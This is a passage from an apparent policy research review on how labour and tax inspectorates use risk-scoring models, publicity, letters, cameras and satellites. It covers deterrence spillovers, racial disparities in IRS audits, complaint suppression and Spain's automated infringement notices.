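Firms also learn from what happens to others. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) used OSHA's lottery to test whether an inspection at one workplace made others safer. After inspectors visited one of a company's sites, the rate of serious injuries at its other sites fell by an average of 2.2% over the following four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same OSHA region.

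Companies had good reason to react this way. If OSHA found a violation at one site and then the same violation at another within three years, it could treat the second as a repeat offence. After a very serious violation, it prioritised inspecting the company's other sites. Head offices can also learn from an inspection and change their procedures at every site, in which case the improvement has little to do with deterrence.

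The researchers found no clear effect on other companies. They defined neighbouring companies in four ways, combining location (the same local labour market or the same postal district) with industry (defined broadly or narrowly). Injuries at neighbouring companies fell slightly under all four definitions, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Wage enforcement may be different. The researchers cite David Weil's finding that when federal wage inspectors visited fast-food restaurants, other chains' restaurants in the same postal district complied better.

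News of a penalty seems to reach more firms than an inspection does. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) studied a policy that OSHA introduced in May 2009. OSHA's regional offices were to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. About 1% of inspections led to penalties that large. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, so the people most likely to read them worked nearby or in the same industry.

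Johnson compared the neighbours of workplaces fined just above the cut-off with the neighbours of those fined just below it. OSHA had not made the cut-offs public, so employers could not have bargained their penalties down to avoid publicity, and he found no sign that inspectors had manipulated the penalties. Both groups had therefore seen OSHA impose almost the same fine nearby, but the first group was more likely to have read about it.

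Regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so in the main comparison, crossing the cut-off raised the probability of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Johnson found that later inspections of workplaces in the same sector and within 5 km recorded 0.40 fewer violations if the original penalty was above the cut-off. If the press releases caused that whole difference, one release led to about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), a 73% reduction from the average of 2.3.

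The 73% estimate is very uncertain. The margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, so the true reduction could be only a fifth. There is stronger evidence that there was some effect. Violations were also lower across wider areas, by about 36% within 10 km and 30% within 50 km, and the improvement did not clearly fade over three years. The most dangerous violations and the number of inspections that followed serious accidents also fell.

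Johnson's study also has a selective-labels problem, because he could count violations only where OSHA had inspected. If a press release prevented accidents at the most dangerous workplaces, inspectors would have had less reason to visit them, and the workplaces they did inspect would have looked safer on average. So he repeated part of the analysis using only planned inspections. Penalties fell by a similar amount, though the estimate was less precise.

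According to the published study, OSHA would have to carry out 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The 2017 draft estimated the same effect on nearby workplaces but gave the number of inspections as "at least 40". The number therefore depends heavily on how one converts violations into inspections, and either version is best read as evidence that publicity is an inexpensive way to improve compliance.

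It is less clear that the press releases worked by making employers afraid of OSHA, because compliance improved only where unions were strong. Fear of an inspector or a fine should have affected employers everywhere. In areas where an above-average share of inspected workplaces had a union, a release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection within 10 km. In other areas, it led to no change. Johnson found the same pattern when comparing states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay union fees. Johnson's explanation is that workers who read about a dangerous employer nearby can press their own for improvements or higher pay if they have enough bargaining power. If so, publicity may do least for workers with little bargaining power, such as migrant farmhands.

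Employers also fixed hazards other than those they had read about. Violations of the standards named in the original case fell, and so did violations of other standards, as one would expect if managers or their workers had become more concerned about safety in general.

Employers responded to the press releases even though the releases did not make an inspection more likely. An unannounced 31-point rise in the chance of inspection had no visible effect. An inspectorate that uses a secret model could therefore publicise penalties from its random visits, including those to firms with low risk scores, so that such firms don't assume they are safe from inspection. OSHA stopped issuing the releases in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

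### Letters and audits in taxation

Threatening an audit by letter costs a tax authority far less than carrying one out. *No Taxation without Information* (Dina Pomeranz, 2015) reports on experiments with more than 400,000 firms in Chile. When the tax authority announced that it would monitor certain firms more closely, their suppliers also paid more value-added tax. A firm that expects an audit wants receipts for everything it buys, and those receipts make it harder for its suppliers to hide their sales.

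In *Heard It Through the Grapevine* (2020), an experiment with American firms, William Boning and colleagues compared letters with visits from tax officers. Visited firms paid substantially more tax. Other clients of the same tax preparers paid slightly more, but the visited firms' subsidiaries paid slightly less. Letters had a much smaller effect on the firms that received them and no detectable effect on others.

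Labour inspectorates could use similar connections. Payroll companies and accountants handle the records of many small employers, so news of an inspection could spread through them. A main contractor worried about a visit might also ask its subcontractors for proof that their workers are registered. A missing guard rail doesn't show up in such records, so letters about safety may have less effect on other firms than letters about tax.

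Firms that expect checks on only one part of their accounts can shift their evasion to another part. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite research from Ecuador, where the tax authority obtained better information about firms' revenue. The firms reported more revenue, but they also raised their reported costs to match and paid about as much tax as before. An employer who learns that a model checks for missing overtime payments could similarly falsify the hours, for example.

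### What an inspectorate could safely disclose

Publishing the hazards and industries that an agency will target tends to improve compliance, while publishing the indicators that its model uses to find offenders may only help them avoid detection. If an agency announces that it will inspect roofing firms for fall hazards this summer, the easiest way for a roofer to prepare is to put up barriers, which is what the agency wants. If it announces that its model flags firms with 25 to 50% part-time staff, an employer can re-register a few workers and carry on underpaying them.

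Naming industries still has a drawback, because firms in other industries learn that they are a lower priority. The agency can limit this effect by changing the list each year and by stating, truthfully, that it will also visit firms in industries that are not on it. Albania's inspectorate already reserves some visits partly for this reason.

None of these studies measured how uninspected employers react to a machine-learning rule that a labour inspectorate uses. OSHA's cut-offs were a red-flag rule, its machine-learning rules were only simulated, and the figures Albania's inspectorate publishes on MIRA describe firms it inspected. The evidence on general deterrence comes from fines, inspections, audits and news reports, so applying it to risk scores takes some guesswork.

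An inspectorate could test this with a trial. It could publish its model's priorities in randomly chosen regions and keep them secret in the rest, then make random visits each year to low-scoring firms in both groups. If violations among those firms rose where the priorities were public, disclosure would be weakening deterrence. If they also rose over several years where the priorities were secret, firms might be learning the rule on their own. The trial would need many more random visits than Albania makes now, and would have to run long enough for firms to notice that no inspector had come.

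## Who is selected unfairly, and who is overlooked?

A targeting model can mistakenly flag a firm that obeys the law, so that the owner loses time to a needless inspection, or pass over a firm that breaks the law, leaving its workers unprotected. Either mistake can be more common for some groups than for others, even if the model has no data on who belongs to which group.

Suppose a town has 1,000 firms, and 20% of them break the law, whoever owns them. A model flags these firms:

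| | Migrant-owned firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 200 | 800 |
| Firms breaking the law | 40 | 160 |
| Lawbreaking firms flagged | 32 (80%) | 80 (50%) |
| Law-abiding firms flagged | 48 (30%) | 64 (10%) |

Migrant owners who obey the law are three times as likely as other law-abiding owners to get a needless visit. But the model misses a fifth of the migrant-owned firms that break the law, compared with half of the other firms that do. If migrant owners mostly employ other migrants, the bias that burdens these owners also protects their workers better than workers at other firms in the town. Whether the model is unfair to migrants therefore depends on whether one considers the owners or the workers.

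Tax audits are simpler in this respect, because a needless audit burdens the person audited and benefits no employee. The best evidence on unfair selection also comes from tax.

### Race and tax audits in the United States

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million American tax returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had audited 780,627 of them in its normal operations. The study also used 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had picked at random and checked almost line by line. These random audits avoid the selective labels problem because they show what the IRS would have found among people it does not normally audit.

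The IRS does not collect data on race. The researchers therefore estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Their method amounts to this formula:

odds of being Black = overall odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Each r is how many times more common the first name, surname or neighbourhood is among Black people than among others. About 12% of taxpayers are Black, so the odds that a random taxpayer is Black are 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or 0.136. If someone's first name is twice as common among Black people, the surname three times and the neighbourhood four times, the odds become 0.136 × 2 × 3 × 4, or about 3.3, which is a probability of 77%. The formula assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which is probably false, but the results barely changed when the researchers used neighbourhood alone.

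They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts the person in the example as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. By this method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9. The second fits a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability of being Black, then compares the two ends of the line, which gives a ratio of 4.7.

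The true gap should lie between the two estimates. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where voters had stated their race. Among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS had audited Black taxpayers more often, so the first method understates the gap. Among people of the same race, audit rates still rose with the estimated probability, so the second method overstates it. The researchers found similar gaps in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

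### Why blind selection produced a gap

Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system to workers on low and middle incomes. In the researchers' main breakdown, over 70% of the gap arose because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants (about 3.00% compared with 1.04%). Only about a fifth arose because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants of every race more heavily than non-claimants. Other ways of dividing up the gap attribute between 32% and 83% of it to the difference in audit rates among claimants.

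Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often even among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. Black claimants' tendency to underreport more therefore does not explain the difference either.

A better explanation is the target the IRS chose. The IRS selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns with the Dependent Database, a program that looks for people claiming credits they are not entitled to. The researchers used the random audits to simulate other targets with the same number of audits. The "true" rankings in the table use what the auditors eventually found, so no agency could use them, but they show what a perfect model would do.

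| How returns are ranked | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A model that predicts overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the IRS's own pattern, while one that predicts all underreported tax reverses it.

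The two targets lead auditors to different kinds of error. Overclaimed credits mostly involve children. A child must live with the claimant for more than half the year, and a man who helps support his unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim for that child. The random audits found mistakes about children on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The people who owe the most unpaid tax hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. They can owe more because the maximum credit limits overclaims but not hidden income.

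Changing the target would also uncover more underreported tax. The total-tax model picked returns with an average of $10,164 in underreported tax, compared with $5,952 for the credit model. But it cost the IRS about $370 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income and about $23 to audit any other EITC return. The change would raise the share of the more expensive audits from 3% to 93% and the total cost nearly tenfold. The extra tax would far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed staff would have to audit fewer people.

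The target explains only part of the gap. A perfect ranking by overclaimed credits would produce a difference of about 1.1 percentage points, but the actual difference was almost 2 points. Poor data probably explain some of the rest. Birth records for children on Black taxpayers' returns were more likely to leave out the father, so the IRS had less evidence to confirm a father's honest claim.

A model that predicts whether someone has underreported at least $100 selected more Black taxpayers than one that predicts the amount underreported, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023). A labour inspectorate makes a similar choice when it decides whether to predict if any violation has occurred or how serious it is.

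These are simulations, and they leave out deterrence and the taxpayers who never answer an audit letter. They are still good evidence that race-blind software can produce a large racial gap, and that officials can shrink or even reverse that gap by choosing a different target for the software.

### The IRS's response

In September 2023 the IRS (2023) told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised substantially fewer mail audits of credit claims. It had also changed how its scoring used information about where children live.

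The IRS division responsible for Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, down from 183,607 in fiscal 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). Such a cut spares many Black taxpayers an audit but does not necessarily make selection more even. If the IRS halved the audit rates for both Black and other claimants, it would still audit Black claimants 2.9 times as often.

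Two IRS machine-learning pilots could change the demographic disparity in audits. One is meant as an alternative to the Dependent Database for finding ineligible claims. The other selects EITC returns with questionable business expenses for audit by mail, which is cheaper than a visit. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had no results from either pilot and had set no goal for how far the disparity should fall. It agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

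Pressure to return to the old target is likely to grow. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the rate of improper payments on refundable tax breaks rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. A Treasury Department advisory subcommittee (2024) had already concluded that outside pressure over such payments influenced how IRS officials set the audit algorithms.

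The costlier audits that the study favours are also harder to staff. The IRS lost a third of its revenue agents and tax examiners in 2025, according to *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026). In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, and that middle earners were the least likely to face one.

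### How it could happen to employers

There seems to be no comparable study of labour inspection, but an inspectorate could easily produce the same kind of gap, most obviously because some violations are quicker to prove than others. An inspector can establish in an hour that a kitchen worker is missing from the register, while proving that a large contractor's self-employed drivers are really employees may take months. If an agency trains its model on proven violations, or judges it by violations found per inspector, the model will rank the kitchen above the contractor. Small firms without a personnel department will then get more visits, though larger employers may be withholding far more pay.

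Incomplete records could have the same effect as the missing fathers on birth certificates. A migrant worker's name may be spelled differently in the tax and social security registers. Software that fails to match the two will report the worker as undeclared, and this will happen most often at firms that employ migrants.

Some employers never answer official letters, and an agency can mistake their failure to reply for evidence of a violation. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, found a similar problem at the IRS. The IRS judged its audit selection partly by how few audits ended with no change to the tax bill, but it also counted a change when the taxpayer failed to reply. IRS officials said their research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Planning from those results could steer audits towards people who don't answer rather than people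 who owe money. GAO recommended leaving these cases out when calculating the share of audits that ended with no change, and the IRS agreed. A labour inspectorate would create the same problem if it recorded a violation when an owner ignored a letter he could not read.

Regional differences are harder to interpret. TIGTA found in 2021 that the IRS audited disproportionately many EITC claimants in five southern states. Huibregtse and Alogogianni asked whether their results for Albania meant that one region complies less or is simply inspected harder, which the data alone cannot settle. Suppose inspectors record violations at 30% of firms in one region and 15% in another. If the first region's inspectors notice 90% of violations and the second region's only 45%, a third of firms in each region are breaking the law.

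Inspectors may well differ in how strict they are, as Chicago's food inspection records suggest. *Equity in the Bureaucracy* (Ho, 2017) found geographic differences in food inspections around Seattle that were due solely to who did the inspecting. A model trained on such records will send more inspectors to regions where inspectors are strict. Honest owners there will get needless visits, and workers in regions with lenient inspectors will be overlooked.

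### Workers who do not complain

Complaints can reveal violations that no register contains, but only if workers dare to make them. Employers can punish a complaint with dismissal, harassment or worse, and a guide from Rutgers (2019) notes that some try to deter complaints before anyone makes one. Workers without legal immigration status have the same formal rights to safety and the minimum wage as their American colleagues, but they also risk deportation. Paula Flores, a farmworker near Bakersfield, California, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that if supervisors threatened workers with immigration enforcement, "obviously, nobody would report anything."

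An early draft by Grittner and Johnson (2020) compared complaints to OSHA with how hazardous workplaces were. On average, more hazardous workplaces had more complaints, but where a larger share of the workers was Hispanic, more hazardous workplaces had fewer. A model that learned the average pattern would therefore rate workplaces with few complaints as safer, even where many workers are Hispanic and few complaints may be a sign of danger.

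Grittner and Johnson also studied Secure Communities, a programme under which local police shared the fingerprints of people they arrested with federal immigration authorities. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021) reports that after counties joined, complaints to safety regulators fell substantially at workplaces with Hispanic workers, while injuries rose. The rise in injuries makes it unlikely that complaints fell because conditions had improved. The researchers' preferred explanation is that employers spent less on safety once they knew their workers were unlikely to complain.

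If so, immigration enforcement makes workplaces more dangerous and also suppresses the complaints that would have brought an inspector. A model that relies on complaints would give a workplace a lower risk score as the danger rose. Barab (2025), in *Immigration Enforcement Undermines Worker Health and Safety*, draws on the study to argue that unions are the remedy. Unions can pass on a complaint without exposing the person who made it, but many of the affected workers have no union.

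An inspectorate could instead look for workplaces with fewer complaints than other data would predict. A meat plant whose workers often end up in hospital but never contact the inspectorate deserves a visit. Hospital data would be better than the employer's injury log, because workers who are afraid to complain may also be afraid to report an injury to their boss.

### Bias from customers' reviews

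Agencies that receive too few complaints may turn to social media, where complaints are plentiful. Altenburger and Ho tested this idea on restaurants and described their findings in Food Safety News (2019). They linked more than 77,000 health inspections in New York to telephone complaints about food poisoning, and more than 13,000 inspections in the Seattle area to 152,000 reviews on Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses. Customers were more likely to complain about Asian restaurants than about other restaurants with the same inspection score.

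Customers may have noticed something the inspectors missed, but Altenburger and Ho think this is unlikely. Most of the risk is in the kitchen, which customers don't see. People also tend to blame the last meal they ate, although food poisoning usually takes days to develop, so prejudice can easily influence their complaints. One reviewer wrote of expecting every restaurant in Chinatown to be dirty. Inspectors who relied on a model trained to predict complaints would end up inspecting restaurants because customers expected them to be dirty.

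Altenburger and Ho tested a statistical correction in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*. The analyst includes the type of restaurant when training the model, so that other features don't act as substitutes for it. When making predictions, the analyst averages over restaurant types so that each restaurant's own type no longer affects its score. The correction can fail when the groups have little in common. If almost every review that mentions dumplings is of an Asian restaurant, the model's estimate of what the word indicates in a steakhouse review is a guess. Altenburger and Ho found that common machine-learning techniques made this problem worse.

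Labour inspectorates that collect workers' posts about employers could have the opposite problem to the restaurant inspectors. They would notice office workers who write fluently about their managers online, but miss a fruit picker who posts nothing or posts in a language the software handles badly.

### When the person scored is an individual

A wrong flag can do far more damage to a person than to a firm. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications. If they suspected fraud, they could stop the benefit and demand back everything the family had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros, even over a small paperwork mistake. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. In 2020 the Dutch data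 protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in January 2021 the government resigned over the scandal.

The model was only part of the cause. Many cases began with investigations of whole childcare agencies, and the repayment rule was ruinous for anyone officials accused. A fairer model would have spread the accusations more evenly but would not have made them any less destructive.

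Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was live-testing a benefits model in November 2026. An earlier model had flagged possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An internal analysis of that model, released in 2024 after a freedom-of-information request, had already found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department defended the model by saying that an official always makes the final decision. This protects claimants only if the official is willing to overrule the software and the claimant doesn't go unpaid in the meantime.

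Most employers can keep trading while an inspector looks through their files, but a family whose benefit is delayed by a check may be unable to pay the rent. About two-thirds of the American EITC audits took place before the IRS had paid the refund, and taxpayers who did not reply usually lost the money. Equality and data protection laws also protect individuals more directly than companies. The main justification for inspecting a firm that turns out to be compliant is protecting workers, which an unnecessary benefit check does not do.

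Labour inspectorates' models may score private individuals as well as firms. A sole trader with a market stall is both a business and a person, and a family that employs a carer is both an employer and a private household. An agency could set a higher threshold for flagging such people and make sure that no score alone can stop a payment or a permit.

### Testing the remedies

Leaving out race, nationality or a similar characteristic is the simplest remedy, but it may not remove bias, because other features, such as a district or a type of business, can carry much of the same information. The IRS, for example, already left race out of its selection. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) note in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* that removing the characteristic often fails to reduce bias and can increase it.

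Changing what the model predicts is better supported by evidence, though only from simulation. A labour inspectorate could predict unpaid wages or serious injuries instead of any violation, which would somewhat reduce scrutiny of small firms with untidy paperwork. But predicting total unpaid wages would lead inspectors to overlook badly underpaid workers at small employers. Predicting the loss per worker would help these workers, but the inspectorate would recover less money overall.

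Lamba and colleagues compared several methods on four real policy problems in which an organisation can help only a fixed number of people. Most worked inconsistently. The one that worked consistently was setting a separate cut-off score for each group, so that the model identifies the same share of true cases in every group without selecting more people in total. In the invented town, the agency would raise the cut-off for migrant-owned firms and lower it for other firms until the model identified the same share of lawbreakers in both groups, somewhere between 50% and 80%.

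The method may itself be unlawful discrimination, because the agency would hold firms to different standards depending on who owns them. It also can't make every measure equal across groups at once. Suppose a model catches 60% of lawbreaking firms and wrongly flags 20% of law-abiding firms in each of two groups. If 30% of firms break the law in the first group and 10% in the second, 56% of the flags will be correct in the first group but only 25% in the second. An agency has to decide which inequality matters most, and the answer may differ for owners and workers.

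An inspectorate can check its error rates by group even if it doesn't use separate cut-offs. But it needs random visits to estimate how many lawbreakers the model missed, which is the error that harms workers. The American study relied on roughly 14,000 random audits a year, a small part of the IRS's work.

An inspectorate would need fewer random visits, but still more than most make. It would need about 300 to each group to have a good chance of telling a violation rate of 20% in one from 30% in another. Pooling three or four years of Albania's random visits would give enough for one comparison, such as small firms against large ones, but not for a separate estimate for every region and nationality.

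Selecting firms at random also wouldn't correct for differences in how strict inspectors are, because each region's own staff would still make the visits. To find out whether Albania's regions differ in compliance or in inspectors' strictness, the inspectorate would have to assign inspectors at random too, sending some to each other's regions. If the higher violation rate followed the inspectors, it would mean they were stricter, whereas if it stayed with the region, it would mean employers there were complying less.

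## Can AI gather the evidence or issue the penalty?

A risk score is a lead, a reason for an inspector to look more closely. A finding is the conclusion that a particular employer broke a particular rule. A sanction is the fine or order that follows. Each needs more proof and more human judgment than the one before it.

| | Example | Proof needed | Judgment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | A camera flags a worker without a helmet | Some reason to suspect a problem | Is this worth an inspector's time? |
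| Finding | The employer supplied no helmets | Evidence about this employer, which it can see and dispute | Is there an innocent explanation? |
| Sanction | A fine | A proven breach and, in many legal systems, fault | How serious was it, and would a warning do? |

An 80% chance that a firm has undeclared workers is an excellent lead. But an agency that fined every firm with that score would fine one innocent employer for every four guilty ones. It also could not tell any of them what they had done wrong, because the score only describes how often similar firms broke the law.

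### What a camera can prove

An ordinary image detector learns from thousands of pictures in which people have marked helmets, ladders or workers. It can find those objects in new pictures, but finding a worker and a conveyor belt in the same picture doesn't show that the worker is breaking a rule by standing there. Newer systems use vision-language models, which process images together with text, so they can compare a scene with the wording of a rule.

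*MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) tested such a system in an underground mine. A small detector checked each camera once a second and discarded pictures with nobody in them. When someone appeared, the larger model received a list of 35 safety rules and three frames from a three-second window. In under half a second, it returned a single code for either one of the rules or "no violation". Models that wrote out their reasoning first were about 5 percentage points more accurate, but they took 4 to 6 seconds, which was too slow for monitoring ten cameras at once.

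The model gave every code a probability, and the system used these to calculate how uncertain it was:

H = −Σ p × log p

The entropy H is zero when the model puts all the probability on one code, and it rises as the probability spreads over more codes. If H was below 0.001, which requires a probability of roughly 99.99% on one code, a reviewer saw only that code. Otherwise the reviewer saw the three most likely codes. A person had to confirm each violation before the system recorded it.

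The trial lasted four months and covered ten cameras. Reviewers confirmed 96 violations. The system alone had found 64, the mine's safety inspectors alone had found 7, and both had found the other 25. In total, the system found 89, which is 2.8 times the inspectors' 32. But it ran 24 hours a day, while the inspectors were on duty for 18. If violations were equally common at all hours, about 67 of the system's 89 happened while an inspector was on duty, which reduces the ratio to about 2.1.

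The inspectors' results also allow a rough estimate of how many violations the system missed. It caught 25 of the 32 violations they found, or 78%. If it caught the same share of all violations, there were about 114, including about 18 that neither the system nor the inspectors found. The true number is probably higher, because violations in poor light or at a distance are hard for both people and software to see.

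Wu and colleagues don't report how many alerts the reviewers rejected, though checking false alerts could be the system's biggest burden. The cameras produced only about one confirmed violation per 300 hours of footage. In an earlier test, the model wrongly flagged 75 of the 130 clips that showed no violation. 88% of its alerts in that test were still correct, but only because 732 of the 862 clips showed a violation. The researchers then trained the model on 2,000 more clips from the mine, and the 130 clips may have been unusually confusing. Even so, reviewers may have had to dismiss many false alerts for each real one.

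The trial is limited evidence for labour inspectorates because the mine was monitoring itself. The model had been trained on footage of the same mine, so an inspector who visits a different site every day couldn't count on the same accuracy. The system was most reliable at spotting phone use (18 out of 18) and missing helmets (12 out of 12), but these are things workers do, and an inspectorate has to show what the employer did. For a missing helmet, that means finding out whether the employer had provided enough helmets and whether supervisors made workers wear them.

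Inspectorates that film workplaces themselves must also consider the rights of the people they film. García Rubio (2026) writes in *Reflexiones y propuestas de revisión sobre la Inspección de Trabajo* that Spanish law requires inspectors to notify only the employer. But in December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about ticket inspectors' body cameras, that people caught on camera have the same right to information as people who hand over their data directly. García Rubio argues that only legislation could relax the duty to inform them for labour inspectors.

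Whether AI can gather evidence or issue penalties will matter more as labour inspectorates adopt the technology. Петров (2026) reports in *Роструд начнет применять ИИ и беспилотники для охраны труда с 2027 года* that Russia's labour inspectorate, Rostrud, plans to use AI and drones from 2027, starting with construction, and has begun testing them.

### Brick kilns and fishing vessels

Satellites can cover places that no inspector has visited. Many brick kilns in South Asia rely on debt bondage, in which a family must work off an advance from the owner. The kilns are often large ovals that are easy to see from above, so software can learn their shape and search a whole country for them. *Slavery from Space* (Boyd et al., 2018) estimated that there were about 55,000 kilns between Pakistan and Bangladesh, based on those that people had marked in sample areas. Lee and colleagues automated the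 search in Bangladesh in *Scalable deep learning to identify brick kilns and aid regulatory capacity* (2021).

Lee and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of Bangladesh's kilns were within a kilometre of a school, which is illegal. A satellite image is almost enough to establish that offence, since an official only has to check the distance and the dates. It can only provide a lead on debt bondage, because a kiln with bonded families looks the same from orbit as one that pays its workers properly. The map is still useful to an inspectorate because it includes kilns that appear in no register.

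In *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor in the world's fishing fleet* (2021), McDonald and colleagues tried to detect forced labour itself. They tracked about 16,000 industrial fishing vessels using the position signals that ships broadcast to avoid collisions, which satellites can pick up. They then trained a model on a small number of vessels with reported forced labour, using features such as time at sea and hours spent fishing. The model classed 14 to 26% of the vessels as high-risk, and between 57,000 and 100,000 people worked on those vessels.

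Nobody had a list of vessels known to be free of forced labour, so the model could only compare the reported cases with vessels where conditions were unknown. Swartz and colleagues objected in the same journal that the method fell short even as a "proof of concept". With so few known cases, the model may have learned to recognise long-distance fishing, or the fleets that attract investigators, rather than signs of forced labour. Port inspectors could reasonably use its scores to decide which crews to interview, especially if they also interviewed some crews from low-scoring vessels to check the scores. Banning a vessel because of its score would punish the owner for using the same route as offenders.

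### Spain's letters to employers

Spain's labour inspectorate already does much of its work without visits. It inspected 690,933 workplaces in 2024 but made only 285,120 visits, according to its *Informe Anual ITSS 2024*, so it inspected at least 58.7% of those workplaces without visiting them. Since November 2017 it has also sent letters to thousands of firms at a time, asking them to correct suspected violations themselves.

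The European Labour Authority's *Notification Letters to companies, Spain* (2025) explains the procedure. An anti-fraud unit searches linked registers for suspicious patterns, such as a café employing the same waiter on a string of short contracts for three years when the law requires a permanent one. The inspectorate sends the firm a letter that describes the pattern and warns that an inspection may follow. It later checks the registers again and sends inspectors to firms that have changed nothing. A firm that corrects the problem before an inspection isn't fined.

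In an early campaign, the inspectorate wrote to 14,000 companies about part-time contracts, and 15% of them revised their declarations. The European Labour Authority also reports that the inspectorate sent about 81,000 letters on temporary contracts, after which 57.8% of the companies made contracts permanent. However, the Inspección de Trabajo y Seguridad Social (2019) reported in a draft plan that this campaign affected 80,529 workers. The 81,000 figure is therefore probably the number of workers, not letters, and the 57.8% may not be a share of companies either.

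One letter can cover many workers. La Marea's *Inspección de Trabajo descubre 122.000 contratos fraudulentos entre enero y julio* (2023) reports that the inspectorate sent 4,600 letters about 45,000 temporary jobs in March 2023, or about ten per letter. Firms had a month to correct the contracts or explain why they were legal. Another 50,000 letters covered 140,000 contracts, many of them seasonal permanent contracts, under which people work only part of each year.

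The inspectorate reports these corrections for 2024:

| Correction | Through campaigns | Through ordinary inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary contracts made permanent | 50,530 | 27,257 | 77,787 |
| Seasonal permanent contracts made ordinary permanent ones | 58,598 | 31,361 | 89,959 |
| Part-time workers' declared hours increased | 29,001 | 12,986 | 41,987 |

The campaigns included inspections of firms that had not responded, so the first column overstates what the letters alone achieved. Some employers would also have changed the contracts anyway, particularly after a labour reform in December 2021 restricted temporary work. The inspectorate has no control group to separate these effects. It could create one by writing to a random half of the flagged firms and waiting a few months before writing to the rest. It should then check whether the workers still have their jobs a year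 later, because an employer can make a contract permanent and then dismiss the worker.

A mistaken letter does far less damage than a mistaken fine, since the firm can explain itself. But a small employer without a lawyer may change a lawful contract to avoid an inspection. The letters also reveal part of the targeting rule, so an employer who declares 20 hours for someone who works 40 could raise the figure to 25 and hope the software no longer flags the contract.

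### Infringement notices without an inspector

A Spanish decree of August 2021 allows a computer to issue infringement notices, which open the procedure for a fine. No inspector has to visit the firm, and no official has to be directly involved. In *El mundo digital y la Inspección de Trabajo*, Díaz Rodríguez (2026) reported that the system had still not started more than four years later and thought it unlikely that it would. The system therefore has no official results, and the main published objections to it come from legal scholars, not courts.

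García Rubio explains that the rules so far cover only social security violations. The head of the inspectorate must first publish a resolution specifying when the computer may be used. According to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Plan Estratégico de la Inspección de Trabajo y Seguridad Social 2025-2027* (2025), the inspectorate will keep working on automated penalties for employers who are late in reporting that a worker has joined or left.

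The government chose late reporting because it is an "objective" kind of violation. If an employer reports on 4 March that someone started work on 1 March, its own entry shows the delay. Few other labour offences are as easy to prove from data. But the program can catch only employers who eventually report, because a firm that never registers its staff provides no dates to compare. If the fines were heavy, an employer who had missed the deadline might enter a false starting date or not register the worker at all.

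The first of Díaz Rodríguez's two main objections concerns proof. The decree requires a notice to set out the "verified facts", but a program verifies only that one entry doesn't match another. Spanish law presumes that what an inspector has personally established is true, so the employer has to disprove it. It isn't clear whether a computer's inference from a register would have the same status. If it did, an employer would have to disprove an inference that might rest on a clerical error.

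His second objection is that Spanish law permits administrative penalties only for intentional or negligent violations. An employer may have missed the deadline because the registration website was down, and a program that compares dates can't take that into account. Under the decree, the automated procedure stops and an official takes over if a firm disputes the facts or raises new circumstances, but that doesn't help employers who never answer official letters.

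Germany is stricter. It allows a fully automated administrative decision only where legislation authorises it and the authority has no discretion and no assessment to make. Spain's social security treasury already automates its demands for unpaid contributions, which is easier to justify because a debt can exist without anyone being at fault. Díaz Rodríguez suggests that Spain could remove the requirement of fault for a few clear-cut offences, such as letting someone start work unregistered. Simple programs could then handle those cases without AI, but employers with a good excuse would lose a defence.

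### Limits set by courts and data-protection law

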